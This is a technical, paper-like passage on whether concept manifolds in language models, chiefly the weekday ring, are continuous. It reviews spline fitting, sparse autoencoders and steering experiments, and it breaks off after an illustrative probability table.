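# Are concept manifolds in language models continuous? How points between known values are represented and read out

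## What it means for a concept to be represented as a continuum

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It computes these probabilities using long lists of numbers, called internal states, in which some concepts have a recognisable shape. The days of the week are the standard example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) plotted the internal states that several models produce for the seven day names. The days lay in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

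Monday and Tuesday are neighbours on that circle. The point halfway between them could stand for late Monday evening, or for doubt about which of the two days is right. It could also stand for nothing in the model's computation, if the circle is only a line we draw through the points for the days.

### From text to probabilities

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then revises the vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the revision at layer $l$ as

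$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $f^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward block, which works only on the current position. Each layer adds its output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. An activation is its value at one token position after one layer.

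After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Tuesday" exceeds that of "Monday" by 4, "Tuesday" is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

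The embedding of "Monday" is the same in every sentence, but its activation a few layers up varies, since attention may have added information from an earlier "late" or "probably". So if ordinary text ever produces an activation between those for Monday and Tuesday, it does so through context. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that interpolating between token embeddings is not meaningful because they form a finite set of separate points, whereas colours in an image vary continuously, as light does. This is a fair point about embeddings, but it doesn't settle whether interpolating between activations is meaningful. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, observe that training a continuous function on discrete symbols does not force it to treat language as discrete.

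Researchers use two tools to study the shape. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which a set of activations spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the first two or three directions gives a picture of a space with thousands of dimensions, but it leaves out any structure in the other directions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual two-dimensional plot of the weekday circle hides bends in a further direction.

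The other tool is steering, in which an experimenter replaces or shifts an activation partway through the computation and lets the remaining layers run. This can put the model at the halfway point between two values even if no sentence would put it there. The location of that point depends on the route between the values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear steering, which follows the straight line between two activations, from manifold steering, which follows a fitted curve. If the days of the week lay on a perfect circle, the two routes would nearly coincide for neighbouring days, because the midpoint of the straight line would be $\cos(\pi/7) \approx 0.90$ of the radius from the centre. Between Monday and Thursday, the midpoint would be only $\cos(3\pi/7) \approx 0.22$ of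 the radius from the centre, far from every day.

### Five claims under one word

A curve or surface of this kind, along which the values of a concept lie in order, is a concept manifold. A value with its own word, such as Monday, is an anchor, and an arc is the stretch of the curve between two neighbouring anchors. To say that the weekday manifold is continuous can mean any of the following:

1. The network computes a continuous function of its activations.
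2. The curve through the seven days has no gaps.
3. Ordinary text produces activations on the arcs.
4. Points on the arcs stand for intermediate values.
5. Later layers use those points as intermediate values.

A standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, can be proved to be continuous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that its final activation is a real-analytic function of its weights and input embeddings. Real-analytic functions equal a convergent power series around every point, so they are continuous and have no kinks. The proof shows that each part of the network is analytic, since projections are polynomials and attention uses exponentials and division, and a finite chain of analytic functions is also analytic. This requires a smooth nonlinearity in the feed-forward blocks.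 Continuity alone requires weaker assumptions, and Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, define a transformer using parts that need only be continuous. The layers above a steered activation consist of the same parts, so the output probabilities also change continuously with that activation.

It follows that the probabilities can never literally jump, so "discrete" has to refer to how steeply they change. Suppose that "Monday" and "Tuesday" are the only possible tokens, and that $t$ runs from 0 at Monday to 1 at Tuesday. If the logit of "Tuesday" minus that of "Monday" is $4(t - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the probability of "Tuesday" rises gradually from 12% to 88% over the whole arc. If the difference is instead $40(t - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the probability is still below 2% at $t = 0.4$ and already above 98% at $t = 0.6$.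 Both functions are continuous, though the second would look like a step on most plots. The most probable token switches abruptly at $t = 0.5$ in both cases, but only because selecting one token is all-or-nothing.

Large models that use a sparse mixture of experts are an exception. In these models, a gate sends each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how two nearly identical inputs on either side of a gate's boundary can go to different blocks, which can make the output discontinuous. The models at the centre of the weekday dispute, such as Llama-3.1-8B, have no such gates.

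Researchers average the activations for each day of the week over many prompts, then fit a spline, which is a smooth curve that passes through chosen points, to the seven resulting centroids. A spline would pass just as smoothly through the centroids of seven unrelated words, so the curve's continuity comes from the fitting method and is not evidence about the model.

That leaves three separate claims in dispute. One is occupancy, the claim that activations from ordinary text land on the arcs. We can test it by collecting activations from real sentences and looking at where they fall. Steering cannot test it, because a network returns some output for any vector. Marro and colleagues make the same point about embeddings. The valid ones form a finite set, but the model's equations accept any vector in between.

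Modell and colleagues provide precise terms for the claim that points on the arcs stand for intermediate values. They define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map takes the values to directions in activation space. Under their assumptions, the directions have the same topology as the values, so an interval gives a curve and a circle gives a loop, but a set of $m$ separate values gives only $m$ separate points.

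Which set of values do the weekdays have? Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The set could contain just these seven numbers, or it could contain every real number from 0 up to 7, with 7 wrapping round to 0. The same distance suits both:

$$d(x, y) = \min(|x - y|,\; 7 - |x - y|)$$

A continuous ring and seven separate points arranged in a ring give the same distances between the days of the week. Monday is one step from Tuesday and three from Thursday whether or not the ring is filled in between neighboring days. So these distances, however well they match the calendar, cannot distinguish the two, and the evidence has to come from the arcs between the days.

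A position on an arc may track an intermediate value without the model using it. Suppose the word "late" shifts the Monday activation slightly towards Tuesday, but later layers read the time of day from another direction in activation space. A researcher could then estimate the hour from the position on the arc, perhaps quite accurately, but the model's answer about the hour would not depend on that position. To test whether the model uses the position, researchers have to move the activation along the arc and check that later computation changes as the intermediate value would require.

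### A time between two days, or doubt between them

A point between Monday and Tuesday might also represent either of two things. The first is a value between the days. Time is continuous through midnight, and 11 p.m. on Monday is closer to Tuesday than to most of Monday. Engels and colleagues had this reading in mind when they compared phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The second is uncertainty between the two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", a test sentence from *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026).

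The two readings make different predictions. 11 p.m. on Monday is still Monday, so if a model encodes time of day along the arc, it should keep treating the day as Monday while its estimate of the hour changes. If it encodes doubt about the day, it should divide its probability between the two day names, and its estimate of the hour need not change. An even split between "Monday" and "Tuesday" at the midpoint is therefore not evidence that the arc encodes time of day. It is only weak evidence for doubt, because if the probabilities change continuously from a Monday answer to a Tuesday answer, the two days must be equally probable somewhere on the way, whether the function is steep or gentle. The evidence for doubt depends on how much of the arc the mixed region takes up.

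A ring is also poorly suited to representing uncertainty. A probability distribution over seven days has six degrees of freedom, because the seven probabilities must sum to one, while a position on the ring has only one. Uncertainty between neighbouring days could lie on the arc that joins them. But the shorter arc between Monday and Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so uncertainty between those two days could not be represented in the same way and would have to lie off the ring, perhaps in its interior.

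Still, the uncertainty reading is worth taking seriously, because probabilities vary continuously even when the things they describe do not. A model could have a continuum of beliefs about a concept with only seven values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) study manifolds on which activations vary with a model's posterior, meaning its probabilities after taking the text into account. They caution that such continuous parameters are harder to identify in general natural language.

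### The continuous manifold assumption

Gupta and colleagues define the "continuous manifold assumption" as the idea that "points throughout the manifold correspond to meaningful values of the represented concept". To establish it, they require evidence that intermediate activations occur naturally and affect later behaviour as intermediate values should. The smoothness of the network and of the spline is not evidence by this standard, which seems right.

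Steering a model to Monday evening has little practical use, but the weekday ring matters because researchers fit curves to other concepts in the same way and then rely on the stretches between the anchors. Assuming that these stretches are continuous lets researchers interpret a position on the curve as a value. It also affects what kind of object they look for. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool, break an activation down into a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers usually treat each direction as a concept that is either present or absent. That interpretation might suit seven separate states well enough. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) start instead from the view that many concepts, such as temperature, vary smoothly along a range, and ask whether the tool can recover the whole curve.

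Some evaluations now use the fitted curves too. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, samples points from a spline through the centroids and steers a model with each one. Under this benchmark, a good representation should yield only valid instances of the concept and, over many samples, cover all of its values. This requires less than the continuous manifold assumption, because a point halfway along an arc can simply produce "Monday", which is a valid day.

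Whether activations fill the curve between anchors matters more directly for steering. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that straight-line steering often goes wrong because it cuts through regions that natural activations avoid, and that following the curve fixes this. They want researchers to look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. But if these activations also avoid the arcs between anchors, a path along the curve leaves the regions where natural activations occur as soon as it leaves an anchor. That path might still be better because it passes through the days in order, but the explanation of why it works would have to change.

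Engels and colleagues hold that the circular representations reflect a continuous notion of time. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the fitted curve, which has a continuous coordinate, as a core part of the model's representation. Gupta and colleagues accept the circular arrangement but interpret it as seven discrete states, with no meaningful values on the arcs between them.

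## Fitting a curve through the seven weekdays

The disputed arcs come from fitting a closed curve through seven averages. Before anyone fitted that curve, Engels and colleagues found the circular arrangement of the days in 2024, with a search that did not use the calendar.

### How the ring turned up

They searched with sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a few directions at a time. An encoder matrix $E$ converts an activation $x$ into a long list of coefficients, and a function called ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder matrix $D$ then adds up its own columns, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training looks for the matrices that minimise

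$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero coefficients times a penalty $\lambda$, though in practice training uses a smoother penalty with a similar effect. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements. For the language model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 elements per layer, sixteen times the number of dimensions in an activation.

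A circle is hard to rebuild this way because almost every point on it needs both of the perpendicular directions that span its plane, and the penalty discourages using both. Engels and colleagues argue that the autoencoder will instead learn many elements that all lie in the plane of the circle. When they trained a small autoencoder with ten elements on points from an artificial circle, the elements did spread out around it, and only some were active for each point. Neighbouring elements on a circle point in similar directions, so a circle should appear as a cluster of dictionary elements linked by high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors).

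In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 elements from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its elements alone and plotted the principal components. In both models one cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the concept was present.

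Calendar order is much less likely to appear by chance than a plot that merely looks striking, a few of which will turn up in any search through thousands. Seven points can be ordered around a loop in 360 ways, and twelve points in about 20 million. Engels and colleagues also tested whether each GPT-2 cluster's plane splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts, which the plane of a true two-dimensional feature should not do. The weekday cluster ranked ninth out of 1,000 on this test.

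They found seven clumps. They note that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing "between" adjacent weekdays, and they base their case for continuity on a separate test of early and late times. Mistral 7B had one extra point on the ring, for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and it also placed "winter" between December and January. But these are further anchors, since each has its own word, and "weekend" names two whole days, not a moment between them. The position of "weekend" suggests that the ring reflects similarity of meaning at least as much as position in time.

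### From seven averages to a closed curve

Later work starts from the seven names and fits a curve through them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a set of prompts for each day that differ between days only in the day itself.
2. Choose a token position and a layer, and record the activation there for every prompt.
3. Average the activations for each day, which gives seven centroids $c_0, \dots, c_6$.
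4. Reduce the number of dimensions with PCA, or keep them all.
5. Give each day a coordinate on a loop of length 1, for example $u_d = d/7$, and fit a periodic cubic spline through the centroids, one dimension at a time.
6. Check that the shortest closed tour of the centroids visits them in calendar order.

A cubic spline uses a separate cubic polynomial for each arc. Neighbouring pieces have the same value, slope and second derivative where they meet. In a periodic spline this also holds where Sunday's arc meets Monday, so the curve closes without a corner.

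The last step guards against imposing an order that the activations lack. If the points had no relation to the calendar, the tour in calendar order would be the shortest about once in 360 times. Gupta and colleagues ran this check on every curve they fitted, and that tour was the shortest each time.

Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they report their main weekday results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but the two groups made different choices at almost every step.

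| Choice | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" | 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." |
| Token position | the last token, just before the answer | the weekday itself |
| Layer | 28 | 2 |
| Prompts averaged per day | 7 with the same correct answer | 20 that name the same day |
| Dimensions | 64 principal components | all 4,096 |
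| Coordinate of each day | angle of its centroid in the first two principal components | $d/7$ |

The most important difference is what the centroids represent. Wurgaft and colleagues count "What day is two days after Monday?" towards the Wednesday centroid, so their ring arranges the days that the model is about to output, whereas the ring of Gupta and colleagues arranges the days that the text mentions. A finding about one ring may therefore not apply to the other.

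The choices of position and layer also depend on each other. On the arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues recovered the right day with perfect accuracy at the weekday token from layer 2 onwards. At the answer position, accuracy was 12% in layer 2, below the 14% expected from guessing, and did not exceed 80% until layer 18, so the early layers have no ring of answers to fit. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 to make sure the model had finished computing the geometry. Gupta and colleagues wanted to study the day, which they expected early layers to represent, while they expected late layers to represent the output.

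They also avoided arithmetic questions, because a prompt whose answer must be one of seven words might force the representation to be discrete, which would bias the test towards their own conclusion. After such a question, the seven day names together receive about 74% of the probability for the next token, compared with 2% at the point in their own sentences where they read the output.

The number of dimensions matters less than the table suggests. Seven points span at most six dimensions, and a spline through them stays within that span. In fact every point on the curve is a weighted sum of the seven centroids, with weights that add up to one. For equally spaced coordinates, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is approximately

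$$0.60\,(c_{\text{Mon}} + c_{\text{Tue}}) - 0.13\,(c_{\text{Sun}} + c_{\text{Wed}}) + 0.04\,(c_{\text{Sat}} + c_{\text{Thu}}) - 0.02\,c_{\text{Fri}}$$

If the centroids lay on a perfect circle, the spline's midpoint between Monday and Tuesday would be 0.998 of the radius from the centre, whereas the midpoint of the straight line would be at 0.90. The spline is therefore a good way to draw a round curve. But its weights depend only on the spacing of the coordinates and would be the same for any seven vectors, and the calculation uses no activations from between Monday and Tuesday.

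The choice of coordinates affects where the middle of an arc is. In one set of prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring centroids were between 44° and 60° apart, whereas seven equal steps would be 51.4° each. With uneven gaps, a curve that uses $d/7$ and one that uses measured angles pass through the same seven centroids, but they take slightly different routes between them and have different halfway points. This doesn't matter if the arcs are only a drawing aid, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read a time of day off the curve.

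### Why seven separate items form a circle

A ring can look like the trace of something continuous. Seven items will form one, however, whenever their similarity depends only on how many steps apart they are and falls off in a suitable way. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a model. Let each day have similarity 1 to itself, 0.6 to the days one step away, 0.3 to those two steps away and 0.2 to those three steps away, counting the shorter way round the week. The similarities form this matrix, with rows and columns running from Monday to Sunday:

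$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this property is circulant, and its eigenvectors, the vectors that it only rescales, are always waves. To see why, take the wave $\cos(\omega j)$ over the days $j$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/7$ so that it completes $k$ full cycles in a week. When the matrix acts on this wave, the two days that lie $m$ steps either side of day $i$ contribute

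$$s_m\left[\cos(\omega(i+m)) + \cos(\omega(i-m))\right] = 2 s_m \cos(\omega m)\cos(\omega i)$$

where $s_m$ is the similarity at $m$ steps. Every contribution contains the factor $\cos(\omega i)$, so the result is the original wave multiplied by a constant. That constant is the eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_k = s_0 + 2\sum_{m=1}^{3} s_m \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{7}\right)$$

A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, except for the constant wave, with $k = 0$. The numbers above give eigenvalues of about 3.20 for the constant wave and 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20 for the pairs with one, two and three cycles.

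Now suppose that these similarities are the inner products of seven activations. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the constant wave, and then ranks the remaining waves by eigenvalue. The first two components are therefore the sine and cosine with one cycle per week. They place day $j$ at

$$0.60\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

These positions are the corners of a regular heptagon, in calendar order, and the plane that contains them accounts for 66% of the variance. The other two pairs account for 23% and 11%, and they bend the figure out of the plane, much as Modell and colleagues observed for real weekday activations. The calculation used seven items and four similarities, and it did not need a value between Monday and Tuesday.

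The ring depends on graded similarity between days. If every pair of different days had similarity 0.4, all six non-constant eigenvalues would equal 0.6 and no plane would stand out. So a ring is evidence that a model represents Monday as closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

That gradation may come from the text a model learns from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. These models encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are close to

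$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the time between them. The part of the matrix for the months is then circulant, and the argument above applies to it with twelve items.

Karkada and colleagues also predict the shape of the loop. They find that the association between two months decays roughly exponentially with the time between them, at a rate set by one parameter $\sigma$. It follows that, if many words share the loop, the wave with $n$ cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$. The one-cycle wave is the largest and produces the circle, and the faster waves add ripples. The predicted curves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia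 and the internal activations of a large language model. The proof covers only the word embeddings, so the match for language models is an empirical finding.

Another study supports the same conclusion. According to Karkada and colleagues, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and shows that nonlinear autoencoders learn circular representations by approximately performing PCA.

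One result from Karkada and colleagues could support a continuous reading. They removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They explain that many other words vary with the time of year, so the months inherit their positions from a hidden variable that affects much of the vocabulary and is continuous in their model. A network that learned from such text might represent the variable itself, including values that fall between months. But the theory predicts positions for words, and the month names occupy only twelve points. Whether anything occupies the rest of the circle depends on whether the text contains expressions for the times in between, and on what the network does with them.

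Wurgaft and colleagues object that training statistics cannot fully explain the geometry. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks over a grid whose nodes were labeled with arbitrary nouns, and the model's activations came to reflect the grid, although nothing in its training data arranges those nouns that way. The objection is a good one, but it has little bearing on continuity, because the nodes of a grid are separate items, like the weekdays.

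### The concept's own space

Modell and colleagues extend their continuous correspondence hypothesis, in which a map $\phi$ takes a concept's values $\mathcal{Z}$ to directions in activation space, into a theory of distance. They add a second hypothesis, that for nearby values the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

$$\mathrm{CosSim}(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g\left(d(z, z')^2\right) \quad \text{whenever } d(z, z') \le \epsilon$$

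Here $g$ is a smooth function with $g'(0) < 0$, so similarity drops as distance grows. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for small $d$ is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A short step of length $d$ through the concept therefore corresponds to a step of length about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space. Adding up short steps gives the paper's main theorem, that the length of a path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. This would explain why distance along a curve can be meaningful when the straight-line distance between its ends is not.

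For the weekdays, the theorem's implications depend on which values $\mathcal{Z}$ contains. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is a continuous week, equal stretches of the ring correspond to equal stretches of time. If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains only seven separate values, no continuous path leads from Monday to Tuesday, so there is no path length to measure. The second hypothesis also holds trivially in this case when $\epsilon$ is smaller than one step, because it then applies to no pair of different days. The theory is consistent with both readings, so it can't be used to decide between them.

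Modell and colleagues choose the space for a concept by looking at plots and drawing on our ordinary understanding of it. For dates, they gave an embedding model a string for each day of the year, such as "1st January", and conjectured that the underlying space is the continuous interval from 0 to 365. Hundreds of closely spaced points make this a natural guess, but the inputs were still separate dates, so the continuum between them is part of the conjecture.

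They also suggest why a model might bend a curve into extra dimensions. Much of what a layer does is linear, and a linear operation can read more functions of a value from a bent curve than from a flat one. From a flat weekday circle, it can read only quantities that rise and fall once a week. If the seven days span all six available dimensions, it can read any function of the day, such as one that picks out Wednesday and Saturday. Seven separate states would provide the same advantage as a continuous ring.

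Supervised multidimensional scaling compares how well different candidate shapes fit a model's activations (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, 2026). For each candidate, a researcher writes down the distances that the shape implies between the values. A line puts Monday and Sunday six steps apart, for example, while a circle puts them one step apart. The method then looks for a linear projection of the activations whose distances best match these. The shape with the smallest mismatch is the best fit.

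This comparison can distinguish a circle from a line, whereas fitting a spline assumes the shape in advance. However, if the seven centroids span six dimensions, a linear projection can map them to any seven points in a plane, including a perfect circle with the days in the wrong order. A close match is evidence for the shape only if the projection is more constrained, for instance by being limited to a few principal components. The comparison also cannot distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points on it, because the distances between the days are the same in both.

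### What a good fit leaves open

The weekday spline passes exactly through all seven centroids, so it has no fitting error by which to judge it. One could test the curve by leaving out Thursday, fitting it through the other six days and measuring how far Thursday lies from it. A small distance would show that the days are regularly arranged, but not that there is anything between them, because the seven-item illustration above would also pass this test and has nothing between the days.

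A good fit doesn't show that the model computes with the ring either. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

Comparing two fitted curves has the same problem, though less obviously. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities for the seven answers, and found that distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99. To examine the geometry between the centroids, they added four points between each pair of days, but they took those points from the two splines rather than from the model's activations or outputs. The correlation is good evidence that the seven days are arranged in matching ways in the two spaces, but between the days it compares one interpolation with another.

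## Moving an activation between weekdays and reading the answer

To find out what a model does with a point on an arc, an experimenter has to steer an activation to that point and record the model's output. Engels and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues all did this with the weekdays. Their results look contradictory, perhaps only because the three groups edited different tokens at different layers and recorded different things.

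### The curve and the straight line

Gupta and colleagues write the edit as

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation for the prompt, $s$ is the day in the prompt, $c_s$ is that day's centroid, and $\sigma(u)$ is the point on the fitted curve at coordinate $u$. The experimenter replaces $a$ with $x$. In "On Monday, she missed her train", choosing Tuesday's coordinate adds $c_{\text{Tue}} - c_{\text{Mon}}$, the difference between the two days' average activations. A coordinate between Monday's and Tuesday's shifts the activation only part of the way along the arc.

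Each activation differs from the average for its day because the rest of the prompt also affects it. If we call this difference $e$, so that $a = c_s + e$, the formula becomes $x = \sigma(u) + e$, which means the edit changes the day and keeps the effect of the rest of the prompt.

The straight path to a target day $t$ is

$$x = a + \lambda\,(c_t - c_s)$$

with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1. The two paths start and finish at the same points. Between Monday and Thursday, the straight one cuts across the inside of the ring, while the curved one passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

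Wurgaft and colleagues overwrite activations instead of adding to them. Their curved path replaces only the top 64 principal components of the activation, whereas their straight path replaces the whole activation. This difference should hardly matter for the weekdays. It would make the comparison unfair if information about the prompt lay outside the 64 components, because only the straight path would erase it. But they computed the components from the task's 49 prompts, and 49 activations can differ from one another in at most 48 directions. The 64 components therefore capture all of those differences, and whatever lies outside them is the same for every prompt.

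### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues wanted a task that requires the model to use the day, so they wrote 49 prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven starting days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and GPT-2 answered 8. Guessing would get about 7 right. GPT-2 also has a weekday ring, so having the ring is not enough to do the arithmetic.

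They then looked for a circle at the token that names the starting day. They reduced the activations to five principal components and trained a linear probe, here a matrix with two rows and five columns, to send each day $\alpha$ (numbered from 0 to 6) to its place on a circle:

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

To replace Monday with Friday, they took Friday's point on the circle, converted it back into an activation with the probe's pseudoinverse, and set every other part of the activation to its average over all the prompts. They averaged the rest because a model may hold a second copy of the day in some other direction, which could interfere with the edit. The edited token then represents the starting day only as a point in a plane.

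The experiment used six swaps for each of the 49 prompts and, for each swap, compared the logit of the new day's answer with that of the original answer. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, swapping the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

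They also tried the plane that their sparse autoencoder search had found without using these prompts. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it worked nearly as well as a probe trained on the arithmetic prompts. On average, the original answer ended up 2.01 below the new one with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 below it with the trained probe. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the trained probe gave almost no gap.

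This is good evidence that later layers use the position in the plane to identify which day the prompt named. But every swap used one of the seven weekday positions on the circle, so the swaps don't test the points between them.

### A map of top answers

Engels and colleagues went further in one experiment on layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They placed the activation at every combination of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre of the circle, ranging from zero to twice its radius, and recorded the day with the highest logit at each point. They interpreted the resulting map as showing that the model encodes the starting day in the angle.

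A map like this shows whether the answers follow calendar order as the angle increases, whether every day has a share of the circle, and whether distance from the centre affects the answer. It could also have refuted the idea of a ring, for instance if a patch of Saturday answers had appeared between Monday's region and Tuesday's.

It can't show how the probabilities change inside a region. Suppose that the logit of the answer belonging to day $j$, which sits at angle $\theta_j$, is

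$$z_j = k\,r\cos(\theta - \theta_j)$$

where $r$ and $\theta$ give the position of the activation and $k$ is a positive constant. This function is about as smooth as one could ask for and has no flat stretches around the days. Yet the highest logit always belongs to the nearest day, whatever the values of $r$ and $k$, so the map consists of seven wedges with sharp edges. Seven separate states, each with a wide region in which nothing changes, would produce the same map.

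A model that did place late Monday evening on the arc would also answer "Wednesday" when asked for the day two days later, because two days after late Monday evening is late Wednesday evening. The task accepts only whole days as answers, so the top answer would not show an intermediate value even if the model had computed one.

### Following the curve near the output

Wurgaft and colleagues recorded probabilities, which are more informative. They edited the activation at the last token of their arithmetic questions in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, where position on the ring corresponds to the day the model is about to output. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of days, they moved the activation from one day's centroid to the other's through 50 points and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts.

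Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight path, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation".

To put a number on the difference, they asked how far the steered outputs lie from the outputs that the model produces on its own. They described each output by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens, and took square roots. The distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ is then the Hellinger distance,

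$$d_H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\right\|$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In this space they fitted a curve through the model's seven average answers. For each point on a steering path, they found the nearest point $q$ on that curve of outputs and calculated

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ match. Adding this up over the 50 points gives what they call the cumulative energy of the path. For the weekdays it was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 on the straight line.

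The gap is statistically reliable, but both totals are small. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday adds about 0.35 to the total if the nearest point on the curve of outputs is pure Monday. The total for the straight line is equivalent to fewer than three such outputs out of 50. So even on the straight line, the output probably stayed close to a normal answer for most of the path and switched quickly between answers.

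A low energy also doesn't show that the change is gradual. The measure depends on how far an output is from the curve of outputs, but not on how fast it moves along the curve. If a model kept giving its usual Monday answer for half of the arc and then switched to its usual Tuesday answer, the energy would be close to zero because both answers lie on the curve. Researchers would call this a quantised readout. A readout is whatever they measure downstream of the edit, and a quantised one stays nearly constant around each anchor, changes quickly between anchors, and goes through them in the right order.

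Nor does the order of the answers require a continuous ring. Take the seven separate items from the illustration in the previous section, whose similarity was 1 to themselves and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to days one, two and three steps away. Let the logit of each day be 20 times its similarity to the current activation. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the similarities are averages of the values at the two ends:

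| Day | Similarity to the midpoint | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.60 | 47% |
| Tuesday | 0.45 | 2% |
| Wednesday | 0.45 | 2% |
| Thursday | 0.60 | 47% |
| Friday | 0.40 | 1% |
| Saturday | 0.30 | 0% |
| Sunday | 0.40 | 1% |

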